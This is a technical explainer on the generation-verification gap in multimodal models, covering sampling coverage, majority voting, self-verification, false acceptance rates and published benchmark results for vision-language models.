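# The generation-verification gap in multimodal models

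## What the generation-verification gap measures

The generation-verification gap is the difference between what an AI model can produce and what it, or another checker, can recognise as correct. Researchers introduced the term for language models that work only with text. They now also apply it to multimodal models, which take in images or video along with text and in some cases produce images or control robots. The gap appears whenever a system produces several answers to one question and has to choose one.

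Suppose a model is asked eight times how many players appear in a photograph of three baseball players, and it answers "three" three times and "four" five times. Choosing the most common answer gives "four". If the model instead compares its eight answers and chooses the best, it may well also choose "four", since five explanations support it. The final answer is then wrong even though the model generated the correct one.

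The eight answers are invented, but the case comes from *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (2026), where a model answered "Four" to a picture of three players and gave that word a probability of 92 percent. Real votes go wrong in the same way. In *VisConf*, Usman, Ayub and colleagues (2026) asked a small open model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, roughly how much of an image two people on a bench took up, and sampled 32 answers. Sixteen were "more than 50%", fifteen were "less than 30%", and one was something else, so the correct answer, "less than 30%", lost by one vote. Many of the wrong answers came with the explanation that the people were the subject of the picture and so must fill most of it.

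### How one model gives eight different answers

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and produces text. An encoder turns each image into embeddings (long lists of numbers) or discrete tokens, which the system then maps into the input space of a language model (Wan, He and colleagues, 2026, *Test-Time Scaling in Multimodal Foundation Models*). The VLM generates text as a text-only model does, with the image as an extra part of the query. It computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), picks one, appends it to the text and repeats.

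Whether a model's answer varies between runs depends on how it picks each token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so it gives the same answer each time. Sampling draws each token at random in proportion to its probability, and the temperature setting controls how often less probable tokens come up. Most current models also write a chain of thought, which is intermediate reasoning before the answer, and one early draw can change everything that follows. When counting players, for example, one sample might start with those in the foreground, while another counts a bystander as a player and carries the mistake into its answer.

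Sampling doesn't guarantee variety. If a model puts 92 percent on "four" and answers in a single token, eight samples will all be "four" about half the time. And every sample starts from the same encoding of the picture, so a detail the encoder lost is missing from all eight.

### The basic measures

Each sampled output is called a candidate. Single-sample accuracy is the average share of questions a model gets right with one candidate. Coverage, which many papers call pass@N, is the share of questions with at least one correct answer among N candidates. Computing coverage requires an answer key, so researchers can measure it, but a deployed system can't achieve it by itself. Coverage is also the maximum accuracy of any rule that only picks among those candidates.

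The simplest such rule is the majority vote, also called self-consistency, which returns the most common answer. It doesn't require judging the quality of answers, but it does require a way to tell when two answers are the same. Numbers and option letters can be matched this way, but *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (Jiang, 2026) points out that images and robot movements can't.

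Best-of-N sampling uses a score instead of a count. It samples N candidates and returns the one that a scorer ranks highest. The scorer is one kind of verifier, which is any model or procedure that judges whether a candidate is correct or which candidate is best. In self-verification, the model that produced the candidates also judges them. For example, in *Aha Moment Revisited*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) put all the candidates into one prompt and had the model complete the sentence "I choose response [number] because". *LLM-as-an-Improver* (2026) describes generation as determining which solutions are available and verification as determining which of them the system returns.

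When a verifier judges each candidate separately, its false acceptance rate matters, meaning the share of incorrect candidates it approves. Rejecting a correct candidate often does little harm, because another correct candidate may survive. According to *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025), high false acceptance is a persistent weakness of the two most common automatic verifiers, reward models (models trained to score outputs) and language models prompted to act as judges.

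### One hundred questions

Suppose a VLM samples eight answers to each of 100 questions. It gets 50 questions right on a single sample, and at least one of the eight answers is correct for 80 questions. The model then selects one of its own eight answers to each question, and 60 of the selected answers are right.

The selection gap is coverage minus the accuracy of the selected answers, or 80 − 60 = 20 points. On twenty questions, the model generated a correct answer but selected a wrong one. The self-verification gain is accuracy after selection minus single-sample accuracy, or 60 − 50 = 10 points. Perfect selection would have gained 80 − 50 = 30 points, so the model achieved one third of the possible gain.

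Calculating the false acceptance rate also requires knowing how many wrong candidates the model approves. With a single-sample accuracy of 50 percent, 400 of the 800 candidates are wrong. If the model approves 100 of those 400, its false acceptance rate is 25 percent. This rate is separate from the selection gap. On the 20 questions with no correct candidate, best-of-N always returns a wrong answer, however good the scorer is, but a verifier with a low false acceptance rate could reject all eight candidates and let the system abstain.

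Published results are similar to the invented ones, though usually less of the gap is recovered. The table compares the example with results from Usman and colleagues on MMMU-Pro, a test of reasoning about images, and from *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) on Video-Holmes, a set of 1,837 six-option questions about videos. All rows use eight candidates, and the last three columns are calculated from the others.

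| Candidates and selection rule | Single sample (%) | Coverage (%) | After selection (%) | Selection gap (points) | Gain over single sample (points) | Headroom recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example, self-verification | 50 | 80 | 60 | 20 | 10 | 33% |
| InternVL3-8B on MMMU-Pro, majority vote | 49.4 | 80.7 | 53.3 | 27.4 | 3.9 | 12% |
| Qwen3.5-27B on Video-Holmes, majority vote | 55.6 | 78.8 | 58.9 | 19.9 | 3.3 | 14% |
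| Qwen3.5-27B on Video-Holmes, self-verification | 55.6 | 78.8 | 59.0 | 19.8 | 3.4 | 14% |
| Qwen3.5-27B on Video-Holmes, GPT-5.6 Sol as verifier | 55.6 | 78.8 | 62.0 | 16.8 | 6.4 | 28% |

In the two middle rows for Video-Holmes, Qwen3.5-27B has a self-verification gain of 3.4 points, while a plain vote over the same candidates gains 3.3. A gain over a single sample therefore doesn't show that a model can judge its own answers or that a verifier is worth running. The gain in the last row is also hard to interpret, because a second model that processes the video again may be answering the question itself, with the candidates as a hint.

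The choice of baseline also changes the size of the result. Yue and Qu (2026), in *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry*, compute a ratio much like headroom recovered, but with the majority vote as the baseline instead of the single sample. By their formula, GPT-5.6 Sol recovers about 16 percent on Video-Holmes, not 28. *When Good Verifiers Go Bad* (2026) divides accuracy after selection by coverage, which would give 60/80, or 75 percent, in the invented example. This overstates the verifier's contribution, since picking candidates at random would already score 50/80, or 63 percent. The ratio is still useful for comparing two verifiers on similar candidates. On MMMU, a related image test, with four candidates per question from the model Qwen3-VL-4B, one verifier reached 71 percent by this measure and another reached 54, while coverage hardly differed (58 and 57 percent).

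Lucky guesses can inflate coverage. With six options, one random guess is correct 17 percent of the time, but eight random guesses include the correct option about 77 percent of the time. Qwen3.5-27B's coverage on Video-Holmes was 78.8 percent. Its single-sample accuracy of 55.6 percent is well above chance, but some of the correct letters in its candidate sets probably have no sound reasoning behind them. No verifier could recover those by checking the reasoning.

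Free-form answers make lucky guesses less likely, but a model can still reach a correct answer through invalid reasoning. Yue and Qu had a language model, GPT-5.4, audit derivations for 195 geometry problems that had at least one correct numerical answer among the candidates. It read one correct-answer derivation per problem, without being told which answers were right, and judged 12 of the 195 to be supported by the premises and 181 to be invalid. Human reviewers agreed with all 20 of the verdicts they checked. The derivations came from one small model on problems chosen for difficulty, so the proportion won't carry over to other settings. But a selection gap measured on final answers can include many answers that a careful checker should reject.

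### Three uses of one name

"Generation-verification gap" has at least three meanings in the literature, and two of them appear in the arithmetic above.

*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "generation-verification gap" for the improvement a model gets by filtering or reweighting its own outputs according to its own checks, and includes this quantity in a formal account of self-improvement. In its example, a model answers a word problem about babysitting wages five times and gets three answers right, for an accuracy of 60 percent. The model then approves three of the five answers, two of which are correct, so accuracy among the approved answers is 66.7 percent and the gap is 6.7 points. The gap is positive even though the model checks poorly, approving one of the two wrong answers and rejecting one of the three right ones. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*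 (2025) uses the term in the same way but selects answers by majority vote, so a gap can exist even when nothing has checked the answers.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues define the gap as coverage minus the success rate of the verification strategy, which is how often a correct answer is generated but not selected. Yue and Qu describe this as the common usage, but they prefer "generation-to-selection gap" for their own results because some of the rules they test, such as voting, involve no verifier.

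In the 100-question example, the gap is 10 points by Song and colleagues' definition and 20 by Saad-Falcon and colleagues'. The two gaps add up to the 30 points between single-sample accuracy and coverage. If the candidates stay fixed and the model gets better at selecting among them, the first gap grows and the second shrinks by the same amount. A larger gap can therefore mean better or worse selection, depending on the definition.

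Wu and colleagues argue that VLMs verify worse than they generate, and they call this deficit the generation-verification gap. Song and colleagues use the term in the opposite sense, so that a large gap means the model's checking is helping. One of Wu and colleagues' results fits both descriptions. On GeoQA, a set of geometry problems with diagrams, the model R1-VL-2B scored 26.9 percent with a single greedy answer, 28.9 percent when it chose among four of its own candidates with the diagram in view, and 30.2 percent by majority vote. Self-verification therefore scored 2 points higher than the single answer but 1.3 points lower than the vote. Wu and colleagues base their argument on the comparison with the vote.

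That comparison is indirect because a vote pools information from every sample. A model can lose to the vote and still judge answers as accurately as it produces them. A direct test would have one model both answer the questions and judge answers to them. Jiang surveyed multimodal agents that learn from their own experience and found that existing audits report only verification results. Generation and verification accuracy are also on different scales. A yes-or-no verdict is right half the time by chance when half the candidates are correct, and if 90 percent of them are correct, a verifier that approves everything scores 90 percent. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) correct for this by subtracting the score of a verifier that always gives the more common verdict.

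To avoid most of the confusion, this report uses "self-verification gain" for the improvement a model gets by selecting among its own answers, and "selection gap" for the correct answers missed by whatever selection rule is used. The claim that a model verifies worse than it generates is best spelled out each time, because there is no single agreed way to measure it.

### Why checking ought to be easier

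All of this rests on an intuition that Song and colleagues state as "verification is easier than generation". For example, solving x³ + 2x = 33 takes some algebra or a series of guesses, but checking a proposed solution takes a single substitution. Substituting 3 gives 27 + 6 = 33, so 3 is correct, while substituting 4 gives 64 + 8 = 72, so 4 is not. Someone who has no idea how to solve cubic equations can still do this check. Davidson and colleagues trace the intuition, for computational problems as opposed to factual recall or aesthetic judgement, to the distinction between P and NP in computer science. It is not known whether every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly, but most computer scientists expect that the answer is no.

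Some evidence from text supports the intuition. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had three language models check their own solutions to hard mathematics problems step by step, with human annotators as the reference. The models consistently judged a higher share of steps correctly than they had written correctly. This is an easier test to pass than it sounds, because a model that approved every step would have the same score on both measures.

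Checking can also be easier than generating when the task involves images. *Online Self-Calibration Against Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which LLaVA-1.5, a VLM, invented a wall clock while describing an image in detail, then correctly answered "No" when asked whether the image contained a clock. Across 500 images, a simple self-verification procedure cut the share of captions with at least one invented object from 49 to 36 percent. The proposed explanation is that during a long description the model starts to rely on what usually appears in such scenes, while a narrow question makes it rely more on the image.

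The count of four baseball players is harder to check because it can't be substituted into the photograph. The model has to find the players again, and in self-verification it uses the same encoder as in the first attempt. Jiang expects the advantage of checking to vary similarly across tasks. It should be large when an agent operates a computer, because the model can tell from the final screen whether the job is done, without replaying the steps. It should be small when a model draws a picture from an open-ended prompt, because judging the picture takes much the same understanding as producing it. Both predictions are inferred from the structure of the tasks and have not been measured.

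## Repeated sampling: why a correct answer appears but loses the vote

A little probability theory explains why a majority vote often misses a correct answer that the model has generated.

### How coverage grows

Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability p each time it samples. A single sample is wrong with probability 1 − p, and if the samples are independent, all N are wrong with probability (1 − p)^N. The probability that at least one is correct is therefore:

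coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^N

With p = 0.3 and eight samples, the chance that every sample is wrong is 0.7^8, or about 0.06, so coverage is 94 percent. With p = 0.01, coverage is 63 percent after 100 samples and nearly 100 percent after 1,000. Coverage approaches 100 percent with enough samples unless p = 0.

A benchmark mixes questions with different values of p, and its coverage is the average of their separate curves. For example, a model could get 30 percent right with a single sample on two hypothetical benchmarks. On the first, every question has p = 0.3, so eight samples cover 94 percent. On the second, half the questions have p = 0.59 and half have p = 0.01, so eight samples cover only 54 percent, and reaching 94 percent takes about 215. The easier half gains little over the first benchmark, where eight samples already cover 94 percent, while coverage of the harder half falls to 8 percent.

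Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, prove that for a given single-sample accuracy, coverage is highest when all questions are equally hard. They also show that if difficulty follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, the uncovered share shrinks roughly in proportion to N^−α. A small α means that there are many questions the model almost never gets right. With α = 0.5, each halving of the uncovered share takes about four times as many samples. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) describes this pattern in Pythia, a family of small language models, on 128 mathematics problems. The failure rate fell exponentially with more samples on each problem, but only as a power law across the whole set.

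### Where the vote ends up

With enough samples, a vote almost always returns the model's most probable answer, whether or not it is correct. Suppose that answer is more probable than the runner-up by a margin d. By the law of large numbers, each answer's share of the samples approaches its probability as the number of samples N grows. Once every share is within d/2 of its probability, the most probable answer has the most votes, and the chance of this approaches 1. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) gives a similar proof that also covers ties. It shows that if a correct and an incorrect answer are equally probable, each finishes ahead about half the time, however many samples the model draws.

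Suppose a question has five possible answers. On each sample, a model gives the correct answer with probability 0.3, one wrong answer with probability 0.4, and each of the other three with probability 0.1. The table shows how coverage and the vote change with the number of samples, with ties broken at random.

| Samples | Coverage | Chance that the vote is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
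| 8 | 94% | 33% |
| 32 | over 99.9% | about 25% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | about 11% |

At first the vote does slightly better than a single sample, because it discards the three scattered answers. After that, drawing more samples makes the leading wrong answer more likely to win. With unlimited samples, a vote's accuracy on a benchmark equals the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is correct. Bay and Yearick call this limit the modal ceiling.

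A vote can also go wrong by chance when the sample is small. In Usman and colleagues' example of two people on a bench, the wrong answer won by one vote. When two answers are this close, the margin between them typically varies by five or six votes from one set of 32 samples to another, so the result doesn't show which answer the model gives more often. More samples would show this, but they would help only if the correct answer were the more common one.

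The correct answer wins if it gets more votes than any single wrong answer, even without a majority. If it has probability 0.3 and seven wrong answers have 0.1 each, the vote converges on the correct answer even though 70 percent of samples are wrong. Voting therefore works best when a model's errors are spread across many different answers.

Voting can raise average accuracy on a benchmark while lowering accuracy on most of its questions. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested two small text-only models, one from the Qwen family and one from the Llama family, on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions with four options each. Voting lowered accuracy on 56.6 percent of the questions for Qwen and 65.7 percent for Llama. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2 to 36.9 percent for Qwen and from 27.3 to 31.3 percent for Llama, because voting can raise accuracy on a question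 by more than it can lower it. If p is the probability that a single sample is correct, then p is below 0.5 when a wrong answer leads, and voting can lower accuracy by at most p. When the correct answer leads with p = 0.3, voting can raise accuracy by up to 70 points. The largest loss on any question was 47 points, and the largest gain was 70.

### The gap in sampling logs

The best-known measurements come from *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), which drew up to 10,000 samples per problem and released the results. The data include 128 problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and 128 from MATH, a harder set. On MATH, the coverage of Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 82.9 percent with 100 samples to 98.44 percent with 10,000. The paper tested three ways of selecting an answer: a majority vote, a reward model, and a vote weighted by the reward model.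 Over the same range, the method that improved most raised its accuracy from 40.50 to 41.41 percent.

The result was different for tasks with automatic tests. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9 percent of the issues with one sample and 56 percent with 250, because running the tests was enough to find the working solutions.

Bay and Yearick reanalysed the GSM8K logs to measure where voting levels off. For MATH, they needed answer text their software could read, so they used a separate log that Hugging Face researchers had released. It contains 256 samples for each of the 500 problems in the MATH-500 subset.

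| Benchmark and model | Samples per problem | Single sample | Coverage | Majority vote | Selection gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 10,000 | 77% | 100% | 87% | 13 |
| GSM8K, Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 10,000 | 93% | 100% | 97% | 3 |
| MATH-500, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 256 | 27% | 88% | 45% | 43 |

On MATH-500, the vote's accuracy had almost stopped improving by 64 samples. The 256 answers to a typical problem were about as varied as if they had been split evenly among 13 different answers. The vote got 45 percent of the problems right, but only 20 percent of the problems had a correct answer in more than half of the samples. So on more than half of the problems the vote got right, the model was usually wrong, but its errors were scattered enough that the correct answer was still the most common.

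All of these models are text-only and date from 2024, so the sizes of their gaps are weak evidence about current systems. The limit on voting is mathematical and applies to any model, but the most common answer may be correct more often in newer models. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested this on Qwen3, a text-only model that can answer with or without a long chain of thought. Turning reasoning on left fewer problems for a vote to lose, as the share with fewer than half of the eight samples correct fell from 37 to 14 percent, averaged over five benchmarks and two model sizes.

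With reasoning on, though, the remaining wrong answers to a problem were more likely to be identical. For the 32-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, the chance that two of them matched rose from 30 to 49 percent, and it rose in all ten of Althoubi's comparisons. When only a minority of samples were correct, the correct answer won the vote 9.8 percent of the time for reasoning models and 14.4 percent for models without reasoning. That difference could be chance, since the better models left few such problems.

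### Voting with vision-language models

Voting improves VLM accuracy only slightly. *Diversity Matters* (Tong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested seven VLMs, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, on six multiple-choice benchmarks covering mathematics, diagrams and general visual reasoning, with 16 samples per question. With chain of thought, voting raised accuracy by about 2 to 4 points on average. When the prompt asked for an answer without reasoning, voting usually added less than 1 point, because most of the 16 answers were the same. The newer Qwen3.5-27B had a similar gain on Video-Holmes.

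Tong and colleagues explain the small gains by correlation between samples. In their mathematical model, all samples are copies of one answer with probability λ, and otherwise they are independent. Copies give the vote nothing to work with, so:

gain from voting = (1 − λ) × (accuracy of a vote over independent samples − single-sample accuracy)

If a vote over independent samples would add 10 points and the correlation λ between samples is 0.7, the actual gain is 3 points. Across the models tested, gains tended to shrink as the correlation grew. On MathVision, where accuracy averaged around 30 percent, this relationship was weaker or even reversed.

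The theorem's condition that single-sample accuracy be above 1/K, where K is the number of options, is too weak to guarantee that voting over independent samples approaches perfect accuracy. In the five-answer example, single-sample accuracy is 0.3, which is above 1/5, but voting accuracy falls to zero. The correct answer has to be the most common one. When it isn't, the bracket in the formula eventually becomes negative, and correlation reduces the harm from voting. This may partly explain why MathVision didn't fit, since the most common answer is probably wrong more often on hard questions.

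Samples don't influence one another, though the word "correlation" can suggest that they do. Once the question and the model are fixed, each sample is a separate draw. Samples look correlated across a benchmark because some questions are easy and others are hard, so answers to the same question tend to be right or wrong together. Bay and Yearick separated this effect from dependence between runs on MATH-500. The correlation across the benchmark was 0.40, of which dependence between runs accounted for only 0.0007. A high correlation in a VLM therefore probably means it gives nearly the same answer to a question every time.

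Tong and colleagues also tried choosing an answer by the style of its reasoning. One method preferred longer explanations, and another preferred those with more phrases such as "wait" or "alternatively". A third combined length, variety of vocabulary, and counts of such phrases and of vague words. None consistently beat taking a single sample. Their explanation is that a model can reason fluently from a misread image, so the quality of the writing is a poor guide to whether the answer is right.

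Combining different models makes errors more varied, but weak or closely related models can then outvote a better one. *Hidden Clones* (2026) combined 17 VLMs on VQAv2, a set of questions about photographs. The best single model scored 86.29 percent and a weighted vote scored 86.70, while choosing the right model for every question would have scored 95.06. On 2.5 percent of the questions, the best model scored 79 percent and the vote scored zero. Five of the 17 models came from the same family and tended to make the same mistakes.

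For such combinations, Tong and colleagues propose choosing the model whose answers agree most with one another. The rule samples each model several times and calculates the share of its answers that went to each option, p(k). It then measures how spread out those shares are, using normalised entropy:

H = −(1 / log K) × Σ p(k) log p(k)

H is 0 when all of a model's answers are the same and 1 when they are evenly spread over the K options. The rule returns the most common answer from the model with the lowest H. Suppose one model gives B in 14 of 16 samples and C in the other two, while each of three weaker models gives A eight times and spreads the rest over the other options. A vote returns A. H is about 0.27 for the first model and about 0.89 for the others, so the entropy rule returns B.

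On four models of similar size, this rule averaged 66.6 percent over the six benchmarks, compared with 63.8 for voting. On four sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, it averaged 71.7 percent, compared with 68.8 for voting and 69.9 for the largest model alone. The largest model's score appears to be an average over single samples, so some of the improvement over it may come from ordinary voting. A vote over that model's own 16 samples would be a fairer baseline.

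The entropy rule also depends on models being less certain when they are wrong. The VLM that confidently counted four players in a photograph of three would have low entropy and could override a less certain model that had the correct answer. With one model, the rule is the same as a majority vote, so it can't select a correct answer that is in the minority. Doing so requires other information about the candidates, such as the model's own judgement of them or its attention to the image.

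### Does coverage show that the model knew the answer?

When a model covers a question but gets it wrong, it did not necessarily know the answer, because the correct sample may have been a lucky guess. With four options, random guessing gives 90 percent coverage after eight samples, but single-sample accuracy is only 25 percent and voting does not improve it. The resulting selection gap of 65 points is larger than any in the sampling logs, even though the guesses involve no knowledge of the answers.

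Real models answer some questions reliably and guess on others. Althoubi estimates the mixture by assuming that a model either always answers a question correctly or guesses evenly among the options. Gemma-3-12B scored 38.6 percent on GPQA-Diamond, where guessing scores 25 percent. Under this assumption, it answers 18 percent of the questions reliably and guesses on the remaining 82 percent, getting a quarter of those right. About 53 percent of its correct answers are then lucky guesses. If it made eight independent guesses on each question it can't answer reliably, its coverage of the whole benchmark would be about 92 percent.

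This estimate is too simple for a model that prefers certain options, since repeating a guess adds no coverage. Guessing can also produce correct answers outside multiple choice. Brown and colleagues found that Pythia-160M, a very small model, solved 0.27 percent of MATH problems with one sample and covered 57 percent with 10,000. One GSM8K problem had a wrong answer in the key, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct "solved" it by matching that answer. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of probability problems whose answers took only 30 different values. A 7-billion-parameter model covered all of them with 8,192 samples.

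There is also evidence that coverage is not just luck. Brown and colleagues read 105 chains of thought that led Llama-3-8B-Instruct to correct answers on GSM8K, and judged 96 valid. Of the 15 chains from problems the model solved at most 10 percent of the time, 11 were valid, and three of the other four came from the problem with the wrong answer key. Rare correct answers can therefore come from sound reasoning, at least on grade-school problems. Yue and Qu's audit of harder geometry problems found the opposite.

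A model might write a correct solution once in 100 samples and still choose its usual mistake when it compares the two. Coverage shows only that the correct answer has some probability of appearing. Even when the derivation is sound, its appearance doesn't show that the model could have identified it as better than the alternatives.

### Separating luck from ability

One control for multimodal models is to repeat the sampling without the visual input. *Watch Before You Answer* (Zhang, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) did this with Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 263,071 training questions. In ten samples, the model got at least one correct answer on 74.5 percent of the video questions and 33.4 percent of the image questions. It was right all ten times on only 7.1 percent of the video questions and 1.0 percent of the image questions. Some of this coverage comes from clues in the wording, general knowledge and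 luck. On the VideoMME benchmark, for example, Gemini-3.1-Pro scored 58.2 percent without the video, compared with 25 percent for random choice. Coverage with the visual input should therefore be compared with coverage without it, using the same number of samples.

This control doesn't catch a model that looks at the image and then guesses. For multiple-choice questions, researchers can reorder the options and check whether the model still chooses the same content. Zhang and colleagues rotated the options this way to filter their training data. With four options, a random guesser gets all four rotations right only 0.4 percent of the time. Free-form questions also help if the possible answers aren't too few or too predictable.

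Another control is to require more than one correct sample. Dragoi and colleagues propose Cover@τ, the share of questions on which at least a fraction τ of the samples are correct. If a model guesses randomly among four options, 90 percent of questions will have at least one correct answer in eight samples, but only 11 percent will have four or more. Ordinary coverage with many samples gives most weight to questions that the model rarely gets right.

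However, a threshold above 0.5 removes every question on which a correct answer lost the vote, because the vote is always correct when more than half of the samples are. It also removes problems that the model solves rarely but by sound reasoning, where a good verifier would help most. A low threshold keeps more of these problems, but also more lucky guesses.

Checking the reasoning could tell the two apart. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proposes CoT-Pass@K, which counts a sample only if both its answer and its chain of thought are correct. In practice, another language model judges the reasoning. In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) tested three such judges on 720 correct solutions to mathematics problems. The judges accepted 93, 98 and 90 percent of the original solutions,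 and 93, 98 and 92 percent when one number in the middle of the reasoning was changed but the final answer was not. A judge might reasonably treat one wrong number as a typing error, but deleting the last quarter of the reasoning hardly changed the acceptance rates either.

An automatic check of this kind can therefore count lucky answers as ability. Human review is more trustworthy but slow, and for a VLM the reviewer also has to compare the reasoning with the image. None of these controls directly tests whether the model can recognize a correct answer. A direct test has the model choose between a correct and an incorrect candidate of its own, shown in both orders. To pass, the model has to choose correctly more often than the 50 percent expected by chance.

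## How well models pick from their own samples

Choosing between one correct and one incorrect candidate is a clean test of a model's judgement, but a working system has a harder task because it may have to choose from eight or sixteen candidates, with an unknown number of them correct. Researchers have tried several ways of asking a model to choose, and the same model can do well with one method and badly with another.

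### Four ways to ask

In the accept-or-reject procedure, the system prompts the model with the question and one candidate to judge whether the candidate is correct, and repeats this for every candidate. If several pass, the system needs a second rule, such as a vote, to pick one. In scoring, the model instead rates each candidate, for example from 1 to 10, and the system returns the candidate with the highest score. Both procedures are pointwise, meaning that the model evaluates one candidate at a time.

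In pairwise verification, the model sees two candidates together and decides which is better, or rates them both. The system then ranks the candidates, usually by counting wins. Sixteen candidates form 16 × 15 / 2 = 120 pairs, so comparing every pair takes 120 calls to the model, while scoring each candidate once takes 16.

The option that uses the least compute is to put all the candidates into one prompt and ask the model for the number of the best one. This takes a single call, but the prompt gets long and the model has to compare every candidate at once.

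### How much an approval tells you

For accept-or-reject, a short formula gives the accuracy of the answers that pass. Suppose a share p of the candidates is correct, and the verifier accepts a share t of the correct ones and a share f of the incorrect ones, so that f is the false acceptance rate. Correct and accepted candidates then make up p·t of the total, and incorrect and accepted candidates make up (1 − p)·f. Dividing the first by the sum of the two gives:

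accuracy of accepted answers = p·t / (p·t + (1 − p)·f)

When half of a model's samples are correct (p = 0.5) and the verifier approves 90 percent of the correct ones (t = 0.9), the accuracy after selection depends on how many wrong ones it also approves. If it approves 70 percent of them (f = 0.7), the accuracy is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.35), or about 56 percent, which is only 6 points higher than without the verifier. If it approves 10 percent of them (f = 0.1), the accuracy is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05), or 90 percent.

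An acceptance rate of 0.9 for correct work is realistic. In *Hard2Verify*, Gemini 2.5 Pro approved 93 percent of the correct steps in its own mathematics solutions. Raising this rate further does little, since with f = 0.7 even a verifier that accepted every correct answer would reach only 59 percent. A verifier that accepted half of the correct answers but only one in ten wrong ones would reach 83 percent.

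The same formula can be written as odds, meaning the ratio of correct to incorrect answers:

odds after checking = odds before checking × t / f

A verifier that accepts 90 percent of correct answers (t = 0.9) multiplies the odds that an accepted answer is correct by about 1.3 if it also accepts 70 percent of wrong answers (f = 0.7), and by 9 if it accepts only 10 percent of them (f = 0.1). On a hard question where one candidate in ten is correct, the lenient verifier raises accuracy among accepted answers from 10 to 12.5 percent, and the strict one raises it to 50 percent. So a verifier that looks good on average can still be weak on questions where the correct answer is in the minority and a vote would miss it.

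False acceptance also determines whether a system can abstain. If all eight candidates are wrong and the verdicts are independent, the strict verifier rejects all eight 43 percent of the time, and the lenient one about once in 15,000 questions.

Running the check twice multiplies the odds by t / f twice only if the errors in the two verdicts are independent. A model that misreads a diagram the same way each time will approve the same wrong answer again.

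### Vision-language models choosing from a list

Wu and colleagues tested the single-prompt procedure on five small VLMs with 2 to 7 billion parameters: R1-VL-2B, R1-VL-7B, VLAA-Thinker-3B, VLAA-Thinker-7B and VL-Rethinker-7B. All five had been trained with reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model samples answers and becomes more likely to repeat the rewarded ones. Text-only models trained this way often start to check and correct themselves as they reason, and Wu and colleagues wanted to know whether VLMs learn to do the same.

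Each model produced four or eight candidate answers to each question and then chose one. The questions came from GeoQA and from MathVista, a broader set of mathematical questions about charts, diagrams and photographs. In a second version of the test, the model chose without seeing the image. The table shows percent accuracy with eight candidates.

| Model | GeoQA, own choice | GeoQA, own choice without image | GeoQA, majority vote | MathVista, own choice | MathVista, own choice without image | MathVista, majority vote |
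|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-VL-2B | 31.2 | 30.2 | 35.1 | 41.5 | 42.0 | 56.4 |
| R1-VL-7B | 45.8 | 46.2 | 46.9 | 61.1 | 63.6 | 66.0 |
| VLAA-Thinker-3B | 23.5 | 28.0 | 48.3 | 48.4 | 45.1 | 65.6 |
| VLAA-Thinker-7B | 52.3 | 52.9 | 57.7 | 70.5 | 66.2 | 74.0 |
| VL-Rethinker-7B | 58.9 | 58.9 | 62.1 | 73.9 | 71.4 | 75.6 |

Including the runs with four candidates, the vote beat the model's own choice when given the image in 19 of 20 comparisons, by an average of 7.6 points. The exception was R1-VL-7B on GeoQA with four candidates, where the model's own choices scored 44.5 percent and the vote scored 44.2. On MathVista with eight candidates, the vote's lead was almost 15 points for R1-VL-2B but less than 2 for VL-Rethinker-7B, the most accurate of the five models.

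Going from four to eight candidates raised the vote's accuracy in nine of ten cases, but it lowered the accuracy of the model's own choices in four.

Some of the vote's advantage comes from how Wu and colleagues set up the test. The model judges the candidates only once, so its choice can be wrong by chance, just as a single answer can. Sampling the judgement several times and taking the most common choice would match the vote more closely. The prompt also asks for the number of the chosen response before the reason, so a model that follows this format picks a candidate without the benefit of a chain of thought.

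The two VLAA-Thinker models often solved the question again instead of judging the candidates, even though the prompt told them to choose a response. Wu and colleagues think this is probably why choosing among candidates lowered accuracy on GeoQA by up to 16.7 points compared with a single greedy answer. A random pick should score about as well as one ordinary sample, so a loss that large suggests that the procedure didn't work as intended. Without these two models, the vote's average advantage shrinks from 7.6 to 4.4 points. The remaining advantage is still clear, but most of it comes from R1-VL-2B and R1-VL-7B on MathVista.

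Wu and colleagues don't report coverage, so the selection gap and the headroom recovered can't be calculated. R1-VL-2B's score of 41.5 percent when it picks its own answer could reflect poor selection or a shortage of good candidates. Voting scored 56.4 percent, so better selection could have added at least 14.9 points.

Larger models may do better. On Video-Holmes, Qwen3.5-27B's own choices matched the vote almost exactly. *Limits and Gains of Test-Time Scaling in Vision-Language Reasoning* also found a difference between closed and open models. When revising their answers over several rounds, closed models improved consistently, while open models had inconsistent results. Open models gained most reliably from an external verifier.

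### Does the image help the model choose?

Withholding the image did not consistently improve the models' choices in Wu and colleagues' results, although they claim that the models chose better without it. Across both tests and both numbers of candidates, withholding the image raised accuracy in 10 comparisons, lowered it in 9 and left it unchanged in 1. On average, accuracy rose by 0.1 points.

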